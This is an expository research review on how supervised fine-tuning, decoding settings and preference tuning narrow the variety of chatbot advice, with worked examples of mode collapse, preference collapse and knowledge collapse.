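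The same people can also lose out each time. Kleinberg and Raghavan mention a job applicant whom every employer rejects because they all use the same algorithm. The ten tired employees who should resign are in a similar position if every chatbot they try recommends talking to the manager.

Crowding is a separate problem, and it arises even when the advice would be right for each person alone. In a hypothetical case, a hundred students choose between two fields. The first pays each student who enters it $100,000 minus $600 for every student who does, and the second always pays $64,000. A student choosing alone should pick the first. If all hundred pick it, they earn $40,000 each. If 60 do, everyone earns $64,000, and if only 30 do, average pay across all hundred rises to $69,400.

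Here a chatbot that picked recommendations at random in sensible proportions would do better than one that always gave the same answer. For the tired employees, always giving the same answer was better, because one person's choice did not change what suited the others. Variety in advice therefore has some value of its own when one person's choosing an option makes that option worse for others.

Real students can see salaries falling and switch fields, which limits the damage. But a degree takes years, so many may have committed to a field before they notice the drop.

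### Knowledge collapse

If people mostly hear about common options, they may eventually stop considering the others. *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) uses the term knowledge collapse for a progressive narrowing of the information available to people and of what they think is worth looking for. Unlike model collapse, it would happen to people, who can choose to look for other information.

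Peterson's simulation represents all there is to know as a bell-shaped curve, with common knowledge in the middle and rare knowledge in the tails. In each of 100 rounds, 25 people can pay full price for a sample from the whole curve, pay less for an AI sample from the middle, or learn nothing. They earn more when their sample brings public knowledge, which is built from the latest 100 samples, closer to the true curve. They also learn from past rewards, so neglected tails can become attractive again.

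On a distance scale from 0 to 1, public knowledge was 0.09 from the truth after nine generations when AI samples cost the same as full ones. The distance was 0.22 when AI samples were 20% cheaper and 0.40 when they were 50% cheaper. People bought the cheaper samples, so public knowledge included less of the distribution's tails.

The result depends heavily on two assumptions. In the main version, the AI leaves out everything more than 0.75 standard deviations from the average, which is over 40% of the curve. When it left out only the 5% or so beyond two standard deviations, the effect was minimal. The main version also replaces the population every ten rounds, and each new generation assumes the knowledge it inherits is the full range. Without this turnover, the tails still thinned, but the loss did not grow over time.

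For the tired employees, the second assumption would mean that fewer people resign, so people hear fewer stories of resignations that went well, and younger workers come to see resigning as unreasonable. This is plausible, but Peterson describes the curve as only a metaphor, and the simulation doesn't measure whether this is happening.

Writers could speed up the process without publishing any AI text. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks ChatGPT for the best movies of all time and then writes the article themselves. AI detectors would not flag the article, even though the movies came from the model. The paper adds that writers who all rely on Google's top results create a similar problem, so AI mainly makes an old habit easier.

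*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* presents a second model, with a similar name but a different mechanism. In this model, people who work out their own problems also add a little to what their community knows. AI recommendations replace some of that effort, so shared knowledge can shrink even if each recommendation suits the person who receives it. Better personalization would not solve this problem. A critique, *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026), accepts that the risk is real but points out that the result depends on how much less effort people make once they have AI, which the original paper did not measure. The critique also questions the assumption that AI cannot create general knowledge itself.

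### What people without an adviser gain

Despite these costs, sound common advice helps people who had none. MIT Sloan, describing research by Choukmhane and colleagues, notes that AI could make financial guidance far more accessible to people who can't afford a professional. The researchers found that GPT-5.2's advice broadly matched what economic theory recommends over a lifetime. If millions of people begin to save for emergencies and spread their investments, their finances will look more alike, and most of them will be better off.

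The gain can still leave some people worse off. Suppose 80 of the hundred tired employees have nobody to ask, and each has a 50% chance of finding the right option alone, whichever option that is. A chatbot then tells all 80 to talk to their manager, and they do.

| Option that suits them | People without an adviser | Right choice before | Right choice after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talk to the manager | 48 | 24 | 48 |
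| Look for another job | 24 | 12 | 0 |
| Resign | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 80 | 40 | 48 |

Overall, eight more people make the right choice, but 16 who would have found a less common option no longer do. The other 20 employees have a good adviser who always finds the right option. If they switched to the chatbot too, only 12 of them would get suitable advice, and the loss of eight would cancel the gain. Shared advice helps most when it reaches people who would otherwise have guessed badly and doesn't replace better advice.

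The evidence that people benefit is mixed. In the British trial, Luettgau and colleagues found no lasting improvement in well-being among people who discussed a problem with GPT-4o, compared with those who chatted about hobbies. A single conversation may be too little to change someone's well-being, and many participants may have had other people to ask. But the result is a reason not to assume that advice helped because people followed it.

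### Careers, moves and investments

There is little evidence that chatbots make people's real decisions more alike. Fortune (2025) reported a survey in which about a quarter of Generation Z had followed career advice from AI and 3% had regrets. This shows that young people use such advice, but not that they are choosing the same careers. The low rate of regret is also hard to interpret, because people are unlikely to regret missing an option they never heard about.

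The British trial recorded whether people followed the advice they received, but its main results don't show whether their choices became more alike. Choukhmane and colleagues' results on investments come from simulated people who always follow GPT-5.2's advice. For moves to another city, the closest evidence is the dilemma in Rahman and colleagues' experiment, where participants advised a stranger and weren't deciding about a move of their own.

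A direct test would compare the jobs, towns or investments that people choose with and without access to a chatbot, and follow those people long enough to see what they actually do. It would also need to record beforehand what each person needed, to tell whether any convergence was a loss.

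## Does likelihood training favour the common answer?

In principle, likelihood training doesn't favour the common answer. If a tenth of the training examples recommend resigning, a model that fits them perfectly recommends resigning a tenth of the time. Rare answers can still disappear because real models don't fit their training examples perfectly, the examples may lack variety, and the software that picks an answer often increases the probability of likely answers first.

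### Why a perfect fit keeps the rare option

Likelihood training minimizes cross-entropy. The loss on each example is −ln q, where q is the probability the model assigned to that example's answer. The loss is 0.51 for an answer with a probability of 60% and 4.61 for one with a probability of 1%. If a share pᵢ of the examples contain recommendation i and the model assigns it probability qᵢ, the average loss is −Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ.

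Suppose that of 100 example replies to the tired employee, 60 recommend talking to the manager (A), 30 recommend looking for another job (B) and 10 recommend resigning (C).

| Model's probabilities for A, B and C | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 0.90 |
| 33% each | 1.10 |
| 90%, 9%, 1% | 1.25 |
| 100%, 0%, 0% | infinite |

The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the proportions in the examples. A model that always recommends A has the highest possible loss, because it gives no probability to other answers that occur in the examples.

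A model gives each option a score and then converts the scores to probabilities. On average, a training step changes the score of option i in proportion to pᵢ − qᵢ, where pᵢ is the option's share of the training data and qᵢ is the model's probability for it. For the model that gives A, B and C probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, the differences are −0.30, +0.21 and +0.09. Training therefore lowers A's score and raises the other two until the model's probabilities match the data.

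The same argument applies to each kind of prompt separately. If most examples about people with savings and a doctor's warning recommend resigning, the ideal model mostly gives such people the same advice. Likelihood training could therefore teach a model to suit its advice to the person's circumstances as well as to vary it, if the examples contain the relevant facts and suitable advice.

But likelihood training copies unsuitable proportions just as faithfully. If everyone who writes an example reply picks the option that suits the most people, all hundred examples recommend A. Option C is then missing from the data before training begins, and the ideal model recommends only A.

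### One answer per prompt

A fine-tuning example typically pairs a prompt with a single answer, and the loss on that example alone is lowest when the model is certain to give that answer. *SED-SFT* (2026), a paper on keeping variety during fine-tuning, argues that cross-entropy therefore quickly drives a model to favour one way of answering. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, warn that a model fine-tuned on a small dataset can also focus on the few answers it has seen and neglect other plausible ones.

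A model learns to vary its answer to a complaint in these proportions only if it treats differently worded complaints as versions of the same question. A model that memorized a hundred wordings separately could recommend A for 60 of them, B for 30 and C for 10, yet always give the same answer to any one wording. Its advice would then depend on how people phrase their complaint.

Rare recommendations also give the model fewer examples to learn from. In a set of 1,000 examples, 100 might recommend resigning. If those 100 cover 20 different situations, the model has an average of only five examples per situation to learn when resigning is justified.

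Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, worked out how small samples affect the variety of answers. They measure the chance that two independent answers agree, which is 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 46% for the proportions above. If a model copied the exact proportions in a random sample of n examples, the expected chance of agreement would be 0.46 + 0.54/n, or about 51% with ten examples. The answers would be slightly too uniform on average because the sample's proportions vary by chance.

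A real model also keeps part of its starting distribution, which can make its answers too varied or too uniform. Suppose training takes a model halfway to the right proportions. If it started at 33% for each option, two of its answers now agree only 37% of the time, which is too little. If it started at 90%, 9% and 1%, two answers agree 60% of the time, which is too much.

Skobelev and colleagues trained small models on two artificial languages with known probabilities and observed both kinds of error. They fitted 100 models at each of 100 sample sizes for each language. Models that started from random settings were too varied with the smallest samples and too uniform with most of the larger ones.

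They also proved that the error in agreement can't exceed the square root of the model's excess loss, meaning its loss above the lowest possible value. For the model at 90%, 9% and 1%, the excess loss is 0.35, so the error can be at most 0.59. The actual error is 0.36. As the excess loss approaches zero, variety must approach the right level. The limit is of little use for long answers, because the tokens' excess losses add up and the limit soon passes 1, the largest possible error.

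### What decoding removes

Even a model with perfect probabilities can lose option C during decoding, when the software picks an answer. The temperature setting, T, raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 100%, so a temperature below 1 favours options that are already likely. A top-p cutoff keeps the most likely options until their combined probability reaches p and discards the rest.

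| Decoding setting | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, no cutoff | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| Top-p 0.9 | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| Temperature 0.6, then top-p 0.95 | 76% | 24% | 0% |

At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities become proportional to 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, so C falls from one answer in ten to about one in 46. The top-p cutoff of 0.9 removes C because A and B together reach 90%.

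The table treats a recommendation as a single choice, but a model generates its reply one token at a time. A reply that ends in advice to resign may begin with the same common words as any other reply, and the cutoff can remove that advice only at a point where the wording differs.

Raising the temperature can make C more likely, but it can also make unsuitable tokens more likely. If A, B and C were the only options, a temperature of 2 would raise C to 19%. But a real model also gives small probabilities to thousands of unsuitable tokens. Suppose A, B and C have 60%, 30% and 9%, and 1,000 nonsensical tokens share the remaining 1% equally. At a temperature of 2, the nonsensical tokens rise to a combined 66% and C falls to 6%.

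Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, found this pattern in real models. They had a model continue a text from each of many possible next tokens and used a second model to judge whether the results made sense. Far down the ranking, sensible tokens were mixed with senseless ones, so no cutoff could keep all the sensible tokens and exclude the rest. Larger models did only slightly better.

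These losses accumulate over an answer. If a cutoff removed 5% of the sensible continuations at each of 30 steps, only about 21% of the sensible answers would remain possible (0.95³⁰). Banayeeanzade and colleagues proved that this share must shrink exponentially if enough steps force such a trade-off. Their experiments followed the branching for only three tokens, so the loss over a whole reply is uncertain.

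They also define diversity as complete only when every valid answer is equally likely. By this standard, a model that gives A, B and C exactly as often as its examples do would score only 82%. Some of the concentration they call miscalibration could therefore accurately reflect uneven data.

### The model that started the discussion

The idea that RLHF causes mode collapse spread partly through a mistake about one model. In November 2022, a forum writer known as janus described strangely repetitive answers from OpenAI's text-davinci-002. For example, when asked for a random number up to 100, the model often chose 97. janus called this behavior "mode collapse" and originally titled the post "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF".

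OpenAI had not trained the model with RLHF. *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), in the copy on the website of Conjecture, the AI safety company where janus worked, opens with this correction. Commenters on janus's separate notice, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, pointed to OpenAI's documentation, which gives the method as supervised fine-tuning on human-written answers and on model answers that raters had scored 7 out of 7. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* gives the same account and adds that OpenAI did use RLHF to train the next model, davinci-003.

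Likelihood training may not have caused text-davinci-002 to favour common answers. Jan Leike, an OpenAI researcher, told one commenter that the highly rated answers used to train it came from "a mix of previously trained models". If some of those models had been through RLHF, text-davinci-002 could have learned the pattern from their answers.

Selecting top-rated answers could also have reduced variety. Suppose raters gave full marks to 50% of replies that recommended A, 40% of those that recommended B and 20% of those that recommended C. The selected examples would then contain 68% A, 27% B and 5% C, and likelihood training would reproduce those proportions. The effect of likelihood training therefore can't be separated from that of people's judgments in text-davinci-002.

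Researchers needed models whose training they controlled. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* was an early attempt to measure the effect of each training stage separately. It distinguished the spread of a model's next-token probabilities from the variety of its finished answers, and found that supervised fine-tuning and reward-based training affected the two differently.

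Klypa and Cherednichenko tested supervised fine-tuning on more and larger models, training six general models of 8 to 14 billion parameters on Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers. They scored the overlap in words and phrases between a model's answers from 0 to 100. On short instructions, the models scored between 8 and 32 before fine-tuning and between 36 and 47 after it. Overlap also rose for stories, except with Qwen3-8B, which had already had other post-training. A model judge rated the fine-tuned models' answers higher, so part of the lost variety was probably poor text.

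### Similar answers after the first stage

By the end of supervised fine-tuning, a model's answers to the same open-ended question are already very similar. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, tested two families of open models, OLMo 3 and Tulu 3, after each stage of post-training. They drew 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended queries from the collection behind *Artificial Hivemind* and calculated the mean cosine similarity of the answers to each query. The table gives the averages.

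| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 |

Later training made answers more uniform overall, but the queries with the most uniform answers after one training stage were mostly the same ones after the next, with rank correlations from 0.870 to 0.994.

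Fortier and colleagues describe the later increases as modest, which fits OLMo better than Tulu. If we measure the remaining variety as 1 minus the similarity, DPO removed 13% to 15% of it in OLMo and about a third in Tulu. Tulu's similarity scores after SFT were also close to the 0.70 to 0.72 that Schaeffer and colleagues found for answers with different ideas. Much of Tulu's clear convergence therefore came with preference tuning.

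The comparison also leaves out the base models, because they need specially written prompts to answer questions. It shows that answers were similar after supervised fine-tuning, but not whether that stage made them similar.

### Rivers, sandwiches and repeated examples

Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B to separate what fine-tuning adds from what a base model already contains. They used 950 general examples and 30 metaphors that taught the model the form "[topic] is a [image]". None of the 30 metaphors used the images they expected to see or concerned the topics they planned to test, which were time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope.

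The fine-tuned model still repeated certain images, including a river for time and a photograph for nostalgia. The most common image for each of the five topics made up 39% of answers on average. When the researchers removed the top-p cutoff of 0.9, the average fell to 30%, so decoding explained some, but not most, of the concentration.

They then added one metaphor per topic to the training examples and observed how often the model used its image.

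- *The favorite image.* One example raised its share to between 48% and 92%, depending on the topic.
- *The sixth most frequent image.* One example left its share between 1% and 12%.
- *An implausible food image.* One example had no effect. After training on "Time is a sandwich", the model never compared time to a sandwich, and a river remained its most common answer, at 48%.

Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can amplify a pattern but can't introduce one under the same conditions. Full fine-tuning, which adjusts all of the model's weights instead of a small added set, gave the same result for the food images.

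The conclusion depends on the number of examples. The model did learn the sandwich metaphor when the researchers repeated it five to seven times in the training set. These copies made up less than 1% of the examples, although the model went through the whole set 14 times. The tests with repeated examples covered only metaphors for time.

The way training changes probabilities probably explains this. Raising an option's score multiplies its odds, so the same increase in score affects common and rare options very differently. Suppose one example multiplies the odds of its image by 20. An image with a 40% share rises to 93%, and one with a 1% share rises to 17%. An image that appears once in 100,000 answers rises only to about once in 5,000, but four such examples would multiply its odds by 160,000 and raise its share to about 62%. Real training is less regular, because each step's effect depends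 on the current probabilities and on the other examples.

This mechanism would matter for advice too. If a model already recommends resigning in 1% of its replies, a few good examples could make it do so noticeably more often. The same examples might have no visible effect on a model that almost never recommends resigning, until enough others were added.

The sandwich result also shows how far real fine-tuning can be from a perfect fit. Only one training example asked for a metaphor about time, so a model that fitted the data perfectly would have answered "sandwich" to that request almost always. The fine-tuned model never gave that answer, because its earlier training outweighed the example.

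Fortier and colleagues found the same or similar favorites in models without fine-tuning. When a prompt began with "Sure! Happy to help", like an assistant's reply, the Llama base model compared time to a river in 87% of its answers. The OLMo and Qwen base models compared it to a thief in 85% and 76% of theirs. With a plainer prompt, the answers were more varied and included a rubber band and a worm.

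Pretraining must have supplied these associations, but it didn't determine which one would become most common. The Llama base model's most common image for language was a bridge, while the fine-tuned version's was a map. In a preliminary analysis, the researchers found that an image's frequency in pretraining text didn't by itself predict convergence. A model learns what tends to follow a particular kind of prompt, so the most common phrase in all text need not be an assistant's most common answer.

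The metaphor results are good evidence that a model can have a usual answer before preference tuning. They are weaker evidence that the same is true for advice, because a metaphor, unlike advice, doesn't have to suit someone's circumstances.

### Examples from two sources or many

How much variety a model loses in supervised fine-tuning depends heavily on the training examples. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* compares two versions of OLMo 3 7B that went through the same sequence of training methods with different data. The Think version learned from about 2.3 million answers with written-out reasoning, all from two other models. The Instruct version learned from about 2.2 million answers from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models.

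The table shows how much variety in meaning each stage removed or restored, as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks.

| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

The Instruct version's fine-tuning started from the Think version rather than the base model. The Think version had already been through its own supervised fine-tuning, and only 38% of the variety was left. Fine-tuning on the broader examples raised this to 62%, so supervised fine-tuning increased variety in this case.

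The number of sources may not be the only reason. The Instruct examples also omitted the written-out reasoning and included different tasks, and retraining an already narrow model may have effects of its own. A cleaner experiment would change only the number of models that supplied the answers.

The Think version lost the most variety on questions that involve values, which are closer to personal advice than mathematics or code. On PRISM, a collection of conversations that includes contested topics, its variety fell by 78% over all of post-training. Two source models may have represented too few points of view.

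Some of the loss of variety on other tasks was an improvement. When the researchers counted only correct answers, less than 10% of the loss remained on one coding test, so most of it had come from wrong answers. On a test of following instructions, 83% of the loss remained. Personal advice has no answer key, so this measurement can't show whether fine-tuning removed reckless suggestions to resign or sensible ones.

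The sampling settings also make rare answers harder to detect. The researchers used a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p cutoff of 0.95 for every model, which would remove option C from the 60/30/10 example. Using the same settings makes the comparison between stages fairer, but an answer that seems to be missing may only have been removed by the cutoff.

### When fine-tuning matches people's answers

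Skobelev and colleagues compared models with people rather than with base models. They fine-tuned four instruction-tuned models, two Gemma and two Qwen, on answers from three large opinion surveys. Each prompt described a demographic group and asked a multiple-choice question. They read the probability of each option directly from the model, so temperature and cutoffs had no effect.

The ratio is the chance that two of a model's answers agree, divided by the chance that two people from the group agree. A ratio of 1 means the model's answers are as varied as people's, and a ratio of 2 means the model offers half as many effective choices. Before fine-tuning, three of the four models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, while the fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, was already close to 1.

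A small amount of fine-tuning made Qwen3.5-2B worse. On the American General Social Survey, its ratio rose from 0.99 to 2.22 before falling again. But with more than about 3,000 examples, all four models had median ratios within 10% of 1 on all three surveys.

Like other measures of variety, this ratio can't show whether a model gives the right answers, so the researchers also checked the proportions. Before fine-tuning, a model typically put between 32% and 76% of its probability on different options from people's answers. After fine-tuning on all the data, this fell to between 6% and 11%.

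The models did this with few examples of each prompt. For the General Social Survey, 3,000 examples covered 376 questions, or about eight per question, and each question appeared with many demographic groups. Training on a single answer per prompt therefore doesn't have to narrow a model's range of answers, if the examples come from many people and the model can generalize across prompts.

Fine-tuning also corrected models that were too varied. In a second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned four models on programs that people had written to solve coding problems. Before training, the two Qwen models' programs varied more than people's, and the two Gemma models' programs varied less. Training moved all four models toward the human level of variety.

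### How the findings fit together

These studies are consistent if supervised fine-tuning moves a model from its existing tendencies toward the answers in its examples. Fortier and colleagues added one unusual metaphor, which was too little to overcome those tendencies. The Think version of OLMo was trained on millions of examples from two models, and its answers became much less varied. The survey models were trained on thousands of answers from many people, and their answers came to vary about as much as people's do.

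The studies also judge diversity by different standards. Skobelev and colleagues compared models with humans, so they counted it as an improvement when training made the overly varied Qwen models' programs more alike and brought them closer to the human level. A comparison with only the models' earlier versions would have shown a loss of diversity. In advice, too, a base model that tells half of all tired employees to resign could become less varied and more useful.

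Fortier and colleagues suggest that more diverse fine-tuning examples might not solve the problem, because convergence begins in pretraining. Given the survey results, this is too pessimistic, at least for short answers with plenty of examples. But those results came from models whose last training step was fine-tuning on people's answers. In the Instruct version of OLMo, DPO came after supervised fine-tuning on the broader examples and removed 23 of the 62 percentage points of variety that remained.

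The survey task was also easier than giving advice in that the researchers could count how often people chose each listed answer, and the models only had to reproduce those proportions for a group. A comparable dataset of advice for tired employees would need thousands of replies from good advisers, with enough detail about each employee to show why one should resign and another should talk to the manager.

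## How does preference tuning amplify the common answer?

Preference tuning multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. A small advantage in reward can therefore make the model give one answer almost every time. The common answer can gain that advantage because most raters slightly prefer it, because the ratings don't show how much a minority needs a different answer, or because raters like familiar text.

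### What the training aims for

In RLHF, the reward model gives each answer a score r, and developers adjust the language model to maximize

expected reward − β × KL divergence from the starting model.

The starting model usually comes from supervised fine-tuning. If the starting model gives answer i probability sᵢ and the tuned model gives it probability pᵢ, the KL divergence is Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/sᵢ). This is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as the probabilities diverge.

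Suppose the starting model advises 60% of tired employees to talk to their manager, 30% to look for another job and 10% to resign. A tuned model that always advised talking to the manager would have a divergence from the starting model of ln(1/0.6) = 0.51, while one that always advised resigning would have a divergence of ln(1/0.1) = 2.30. The penalty is therefore much smaller for collapsing onto a common answer than onto a rare one.

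Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, show which probabilities maximize this objective.

1. Written out, the objective is Σ pᵢrᵢ − β Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/sᵢ).
2. Because rᵢ equals β ln exp(rᵢ/β), the two sums combine into −β Σ pᵢ ln[pᵢ / (sᵢ exp(rᵢ/β))].
3. Let Z be the sum of sᵢ exp(rᵢ/β) over all answers, and let pᵢ* = sᵢ exp(rᵢ/β) / Z, so that the pᵢ* add up to 1. The objective becomes β ln Z − β Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/pᵢ*).
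4. The first term doesn't depend on the tuned model. The sum in the second term is the KL divergence between p and p*, which is never negative and is zero only when p = p*.

The best possible tuned model therefore gives each answer its starting probability times exp(reward/β), rescaled so the probabilities sum to 1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* treats this training as an application of Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. It also warns that maximizing reward without a penalty makes the distribution collapse. DPO has the same optimum in theory.

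Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another removes Z:

p_A* / p_B* = (s_A / s_B) × exp((r_A − r_B)/β)

If A and B have the same reward, the exponential is 1 and the ratio of their probabilities doesn't change, whatever the value of β. If all three recommendations have equal rewards, a model that starts at 60%, 30% and 10% stays there, and so does one that starts at 90%, 9% and 1%. So in the ideal case, collapse requires a skewed starting distribution, a difference in rewards, or both.

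Even a small difference in reward can make the common answer much more dominant. If A's reward is 0.1 higher than the other two and β is 0.1, the 60/30/10 split becomes 80/15/5. With the same rewards and β = 0.01, A's share exceeds 99.99%. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so a value of β is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards.

### How a 60% majority becomes 98%

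Reward models usually learn from pairs of answers. The standard Bradley-Terry model assumes that raters prefer A to B with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))), so the reward gap, r_A − r_B, is the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers A. If 60% of raters prefer A, the odds are 60 to 40 and the gap is ln 1.5, or about 0.41.

The tuned model's odds of recommending A are then its starting odds times 1.5^(1/β). The table shows A's final share for three starting points.

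| β | A starts at 10% | A starts at 50% | A starts at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.4% | 51.0% | 90.4% |
| 1 | 14.3% | 60.0% | 93.1% |
| 0.5 | 20.0% | 69.2% | 95.3% |
| 0.1 | 86.5% | 98.3% | 99.8% |

Starting from equal probabilities, β = 1 reproduces the raters' 60–40 split, while β = 0.1 turns it into 98.3% against 1.7%. The reward model recorded the raters' split exactly, so the exaggeration comes from the optimization.

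Xiao and colleagues consider an even closer vote, in which 51% of raters prefer one of two answers. If training has no penalty, the ideal model gives that answer every time. With a penalty, a model that starts out giving each answer half the time ends up giving the preferred one 60% of the time at β = 0.1 and 98% at β = 0.01.

Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case preference collapse, in which minority preferences have almost no effect on the model's answers. They trace it to the starting model as well as to β. Even at β = 1, the tuned model matches the raters' preferences only if the starting model gave the answers equal probability. If the starting model gives A 99% and C 1%, and 70% of raters prefer C, the tuned model at β = 1 still gives C only 2.3%.

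Tuning can also count an option's popularity twice if the model already favors popular options. Suppose a model has learned from its examples to recommend A, B and C 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, and raters then favor them in the same proportions, preferring A to B by two to one and B to C by three to one. At β = 1, the tuned model's shares are proportional to the squares of the original shares (36:9:1), so it recommends A 78% of the time, B 20% and C 2%.

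Amplification can help when a chatbot gives one recommendation and knows only that the user's job is tiring, because always recommending A serves more people than choosing among the options at random with 60/30/10 odds. It does harm when the chatbot could have listed the options or asked a question first, and when it keeps recommending A to people whose messages show that they need something else.

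The formula applies to each prompt separately, so a small β can also favor a rare option. Take the woman with a year's savings whose doctor has told her to stop working. Suppose 10% of the starting model's answers tell her to resign, but 60% of raters who read her message prefer that advice to suggesting she talk to her manager. The first column of the table then applies to resigning, and its share of answers rises to 20% at β = 0.5 and to 86.5% at β = 0.1.

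*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) gives a formula for the value of β at which the two answers become equally likely. That value is the reward gap divided by the difference between the logarithms of the starting probabilities. For the woman with savings, it is 0.41 / ln 9, or about 0.18. Above it, the model's answers mostly reflect its starting probabilities, and below it they mostly reflect the raters' preferences. In a simulation with two good answers, the formula predicted that the more common but lower-scoring one would lose its lead at β = 0.132, and it did so between 0.15 and 0.10.

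A weak penalty can make advice fit the user's situation better when the prompt includes the relevant facts and raters take them into account. When those facts are missing, the same penalty makes the advice nearly uniform.

### Raters with different needs

Majority amplification starts from an accurate count of preferences, but a count can mislead if people differ in how much an answer matters to them. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Their ratings train the chatbot to mention the grant less, which is slightly more convenient for them, but some of the other users may never learn how they could afford college.

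Siththaranjan and colleagues call an unrecorded influence on the ratings "hidden context". Here, the hidden context is the rater's income. The reward model receives only the question and the two answers, so it must give each answer a single score for both rich and poor students.

The same thing could happen if the hundred tired employees compared a short reply about talking to the manager with a longer one that also explains when resigning makes sense. On a scale from 0 to 1, the longer reply might be worth 0.02 less to 90 of them, who find it a little tedious, and 1 more to the ten who should resign. It would be better overall, with a total gain of 10 and a total loss of 1.8. But if everyone picked the reply they liked better, the short one would win 90 votes to 10. The reward gap would be ln 9, and at β = 0.1 a model that started out equally likely to write either reply would almost never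 write the longer one.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, with more than two answers, a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks them by Borda count, which is the average share of raters who prefer an answer to each of the others. The result assumes unlimited data in which every pair appears equally often.

The Borda count favors answers that few people dislike, so it can even rank the option that suits the most people second. Suppose the hundred employees rank the three recommendations as follows, and only each employee's first choice would suit them.

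| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | A, talk to the manager | B, look for another job | C, resign |
| 30 | B, look for another job | C, resign | A, talk to the manager |
| 10 | C, resign | B, look for another job | A, talk to the manager |

A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and 60% with C. B wins 40% against A and 90% against C, averaging 65%, while C averages 25%. The reward model therefore scores B highest, although A suits twice as many people. B's reward is only about 0.15 higher than A's, but if all three answers start out equally likely, tuning with β = 0.1 raises B's probability to 81% and leaves A with 19% and C with almost nothing.

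Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that a ranking learned from pooled comparisons still matches the ranking by average benefit if individual differences are independent and equally spread for every answer. Advice to resign probably doesn't meet that condition, since it can be very valuable to a few people and useless or harmful to the rest. The researchers also proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone if people simply pick whichever answer they like better.

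Real choices are noisier, and the noise carries some information about the strength of a preference, because people choose almost at random when their preference is weak and consistently when it is strong. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) includes this in its model. A rater prefers the first answer with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−k × difference in benefit)), where a larger k means that raters more consistently choose the answer that is better for them. The paper writes k as β, but this report uses k to avoid confusion with the KL weight, which works in the opposite direction.

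At k = 5, the 90 employees who find the longer reply slightly tedious choose the short one only 52.5% of the time, while the ten who need the longer reply choose it 99.3% of the time. The longer reply wins with about 53% of the votes. Noise reverses the result because the 90 employees have only a mild preference, so their votes split almost evenly.

However, it doesn't always help the minority. Gölz and colleagues measure the loss by dividing the highest possible average benefit by the average benefit achieved. If each rater makes a single comparison, every method has some population for which this ratio is at least (k/2) × (1 + e⁻ᵏ)/(1 − e⁻ᵏ), even without a KL penalty. At k = 5 that is about 2.5, so users in that population get at most 40% of the possible benefit on average.

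RLHF and DPO can do worse, with a worst-case ratio of at least roughly k when KL divergence isn't limited. The ratio can grow exponentially with k when training must stay close to the starting model, and it can be arbitrarily large if developers choose pairs in a way that makes some answers appear together more often. These results are for the least favorable population, so they don't show how much benefit users of a typical chatbot lose.

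Siththaranjan and colleagues found experimental evidence that pooling ratings changes what a reward model learns, although their experiment concerned different instructions to raters, not different personal needs. In their dataset, some raters had chosen the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. The researchers tested whether reward models preferred a harmful reply to a safe one on prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards. A model trained only on the helpfulness ratings preferred the harmful reply for 52% of the prompts, and one trained only on the harmlessness ratings did so for 4%. A model trained on both preferred it for 25%, so it followed neither standard consistently.

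Raters often disagree even when they have the same instructions. Xiao and colleagues cite disagreement rates of 23% and 37% from two earlier projects with trained raters. These figures don't separate careless ratings from real differences in need, and a reward model trained on the pooled data can't separate them either.

### Familiar text as a tie-breaker

Even raters who agree about which advice is useful may prefer the version that sounds more familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call this typicality bias in *Verbalized Sampling*. They base the idea on psychological research in which people liked things more after repeated exposure and judged easy-to-read text to be more truthful.

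Their model splits the reward for an answer into its true usefulness and a bonus for typicality:

reward = true usefulness + α × ln(starting probability)

The full version also has a noise term that is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it doesn't affect their relative probabilities. If α is above zero, the more probable of two equally useful answers gets the higher reward.

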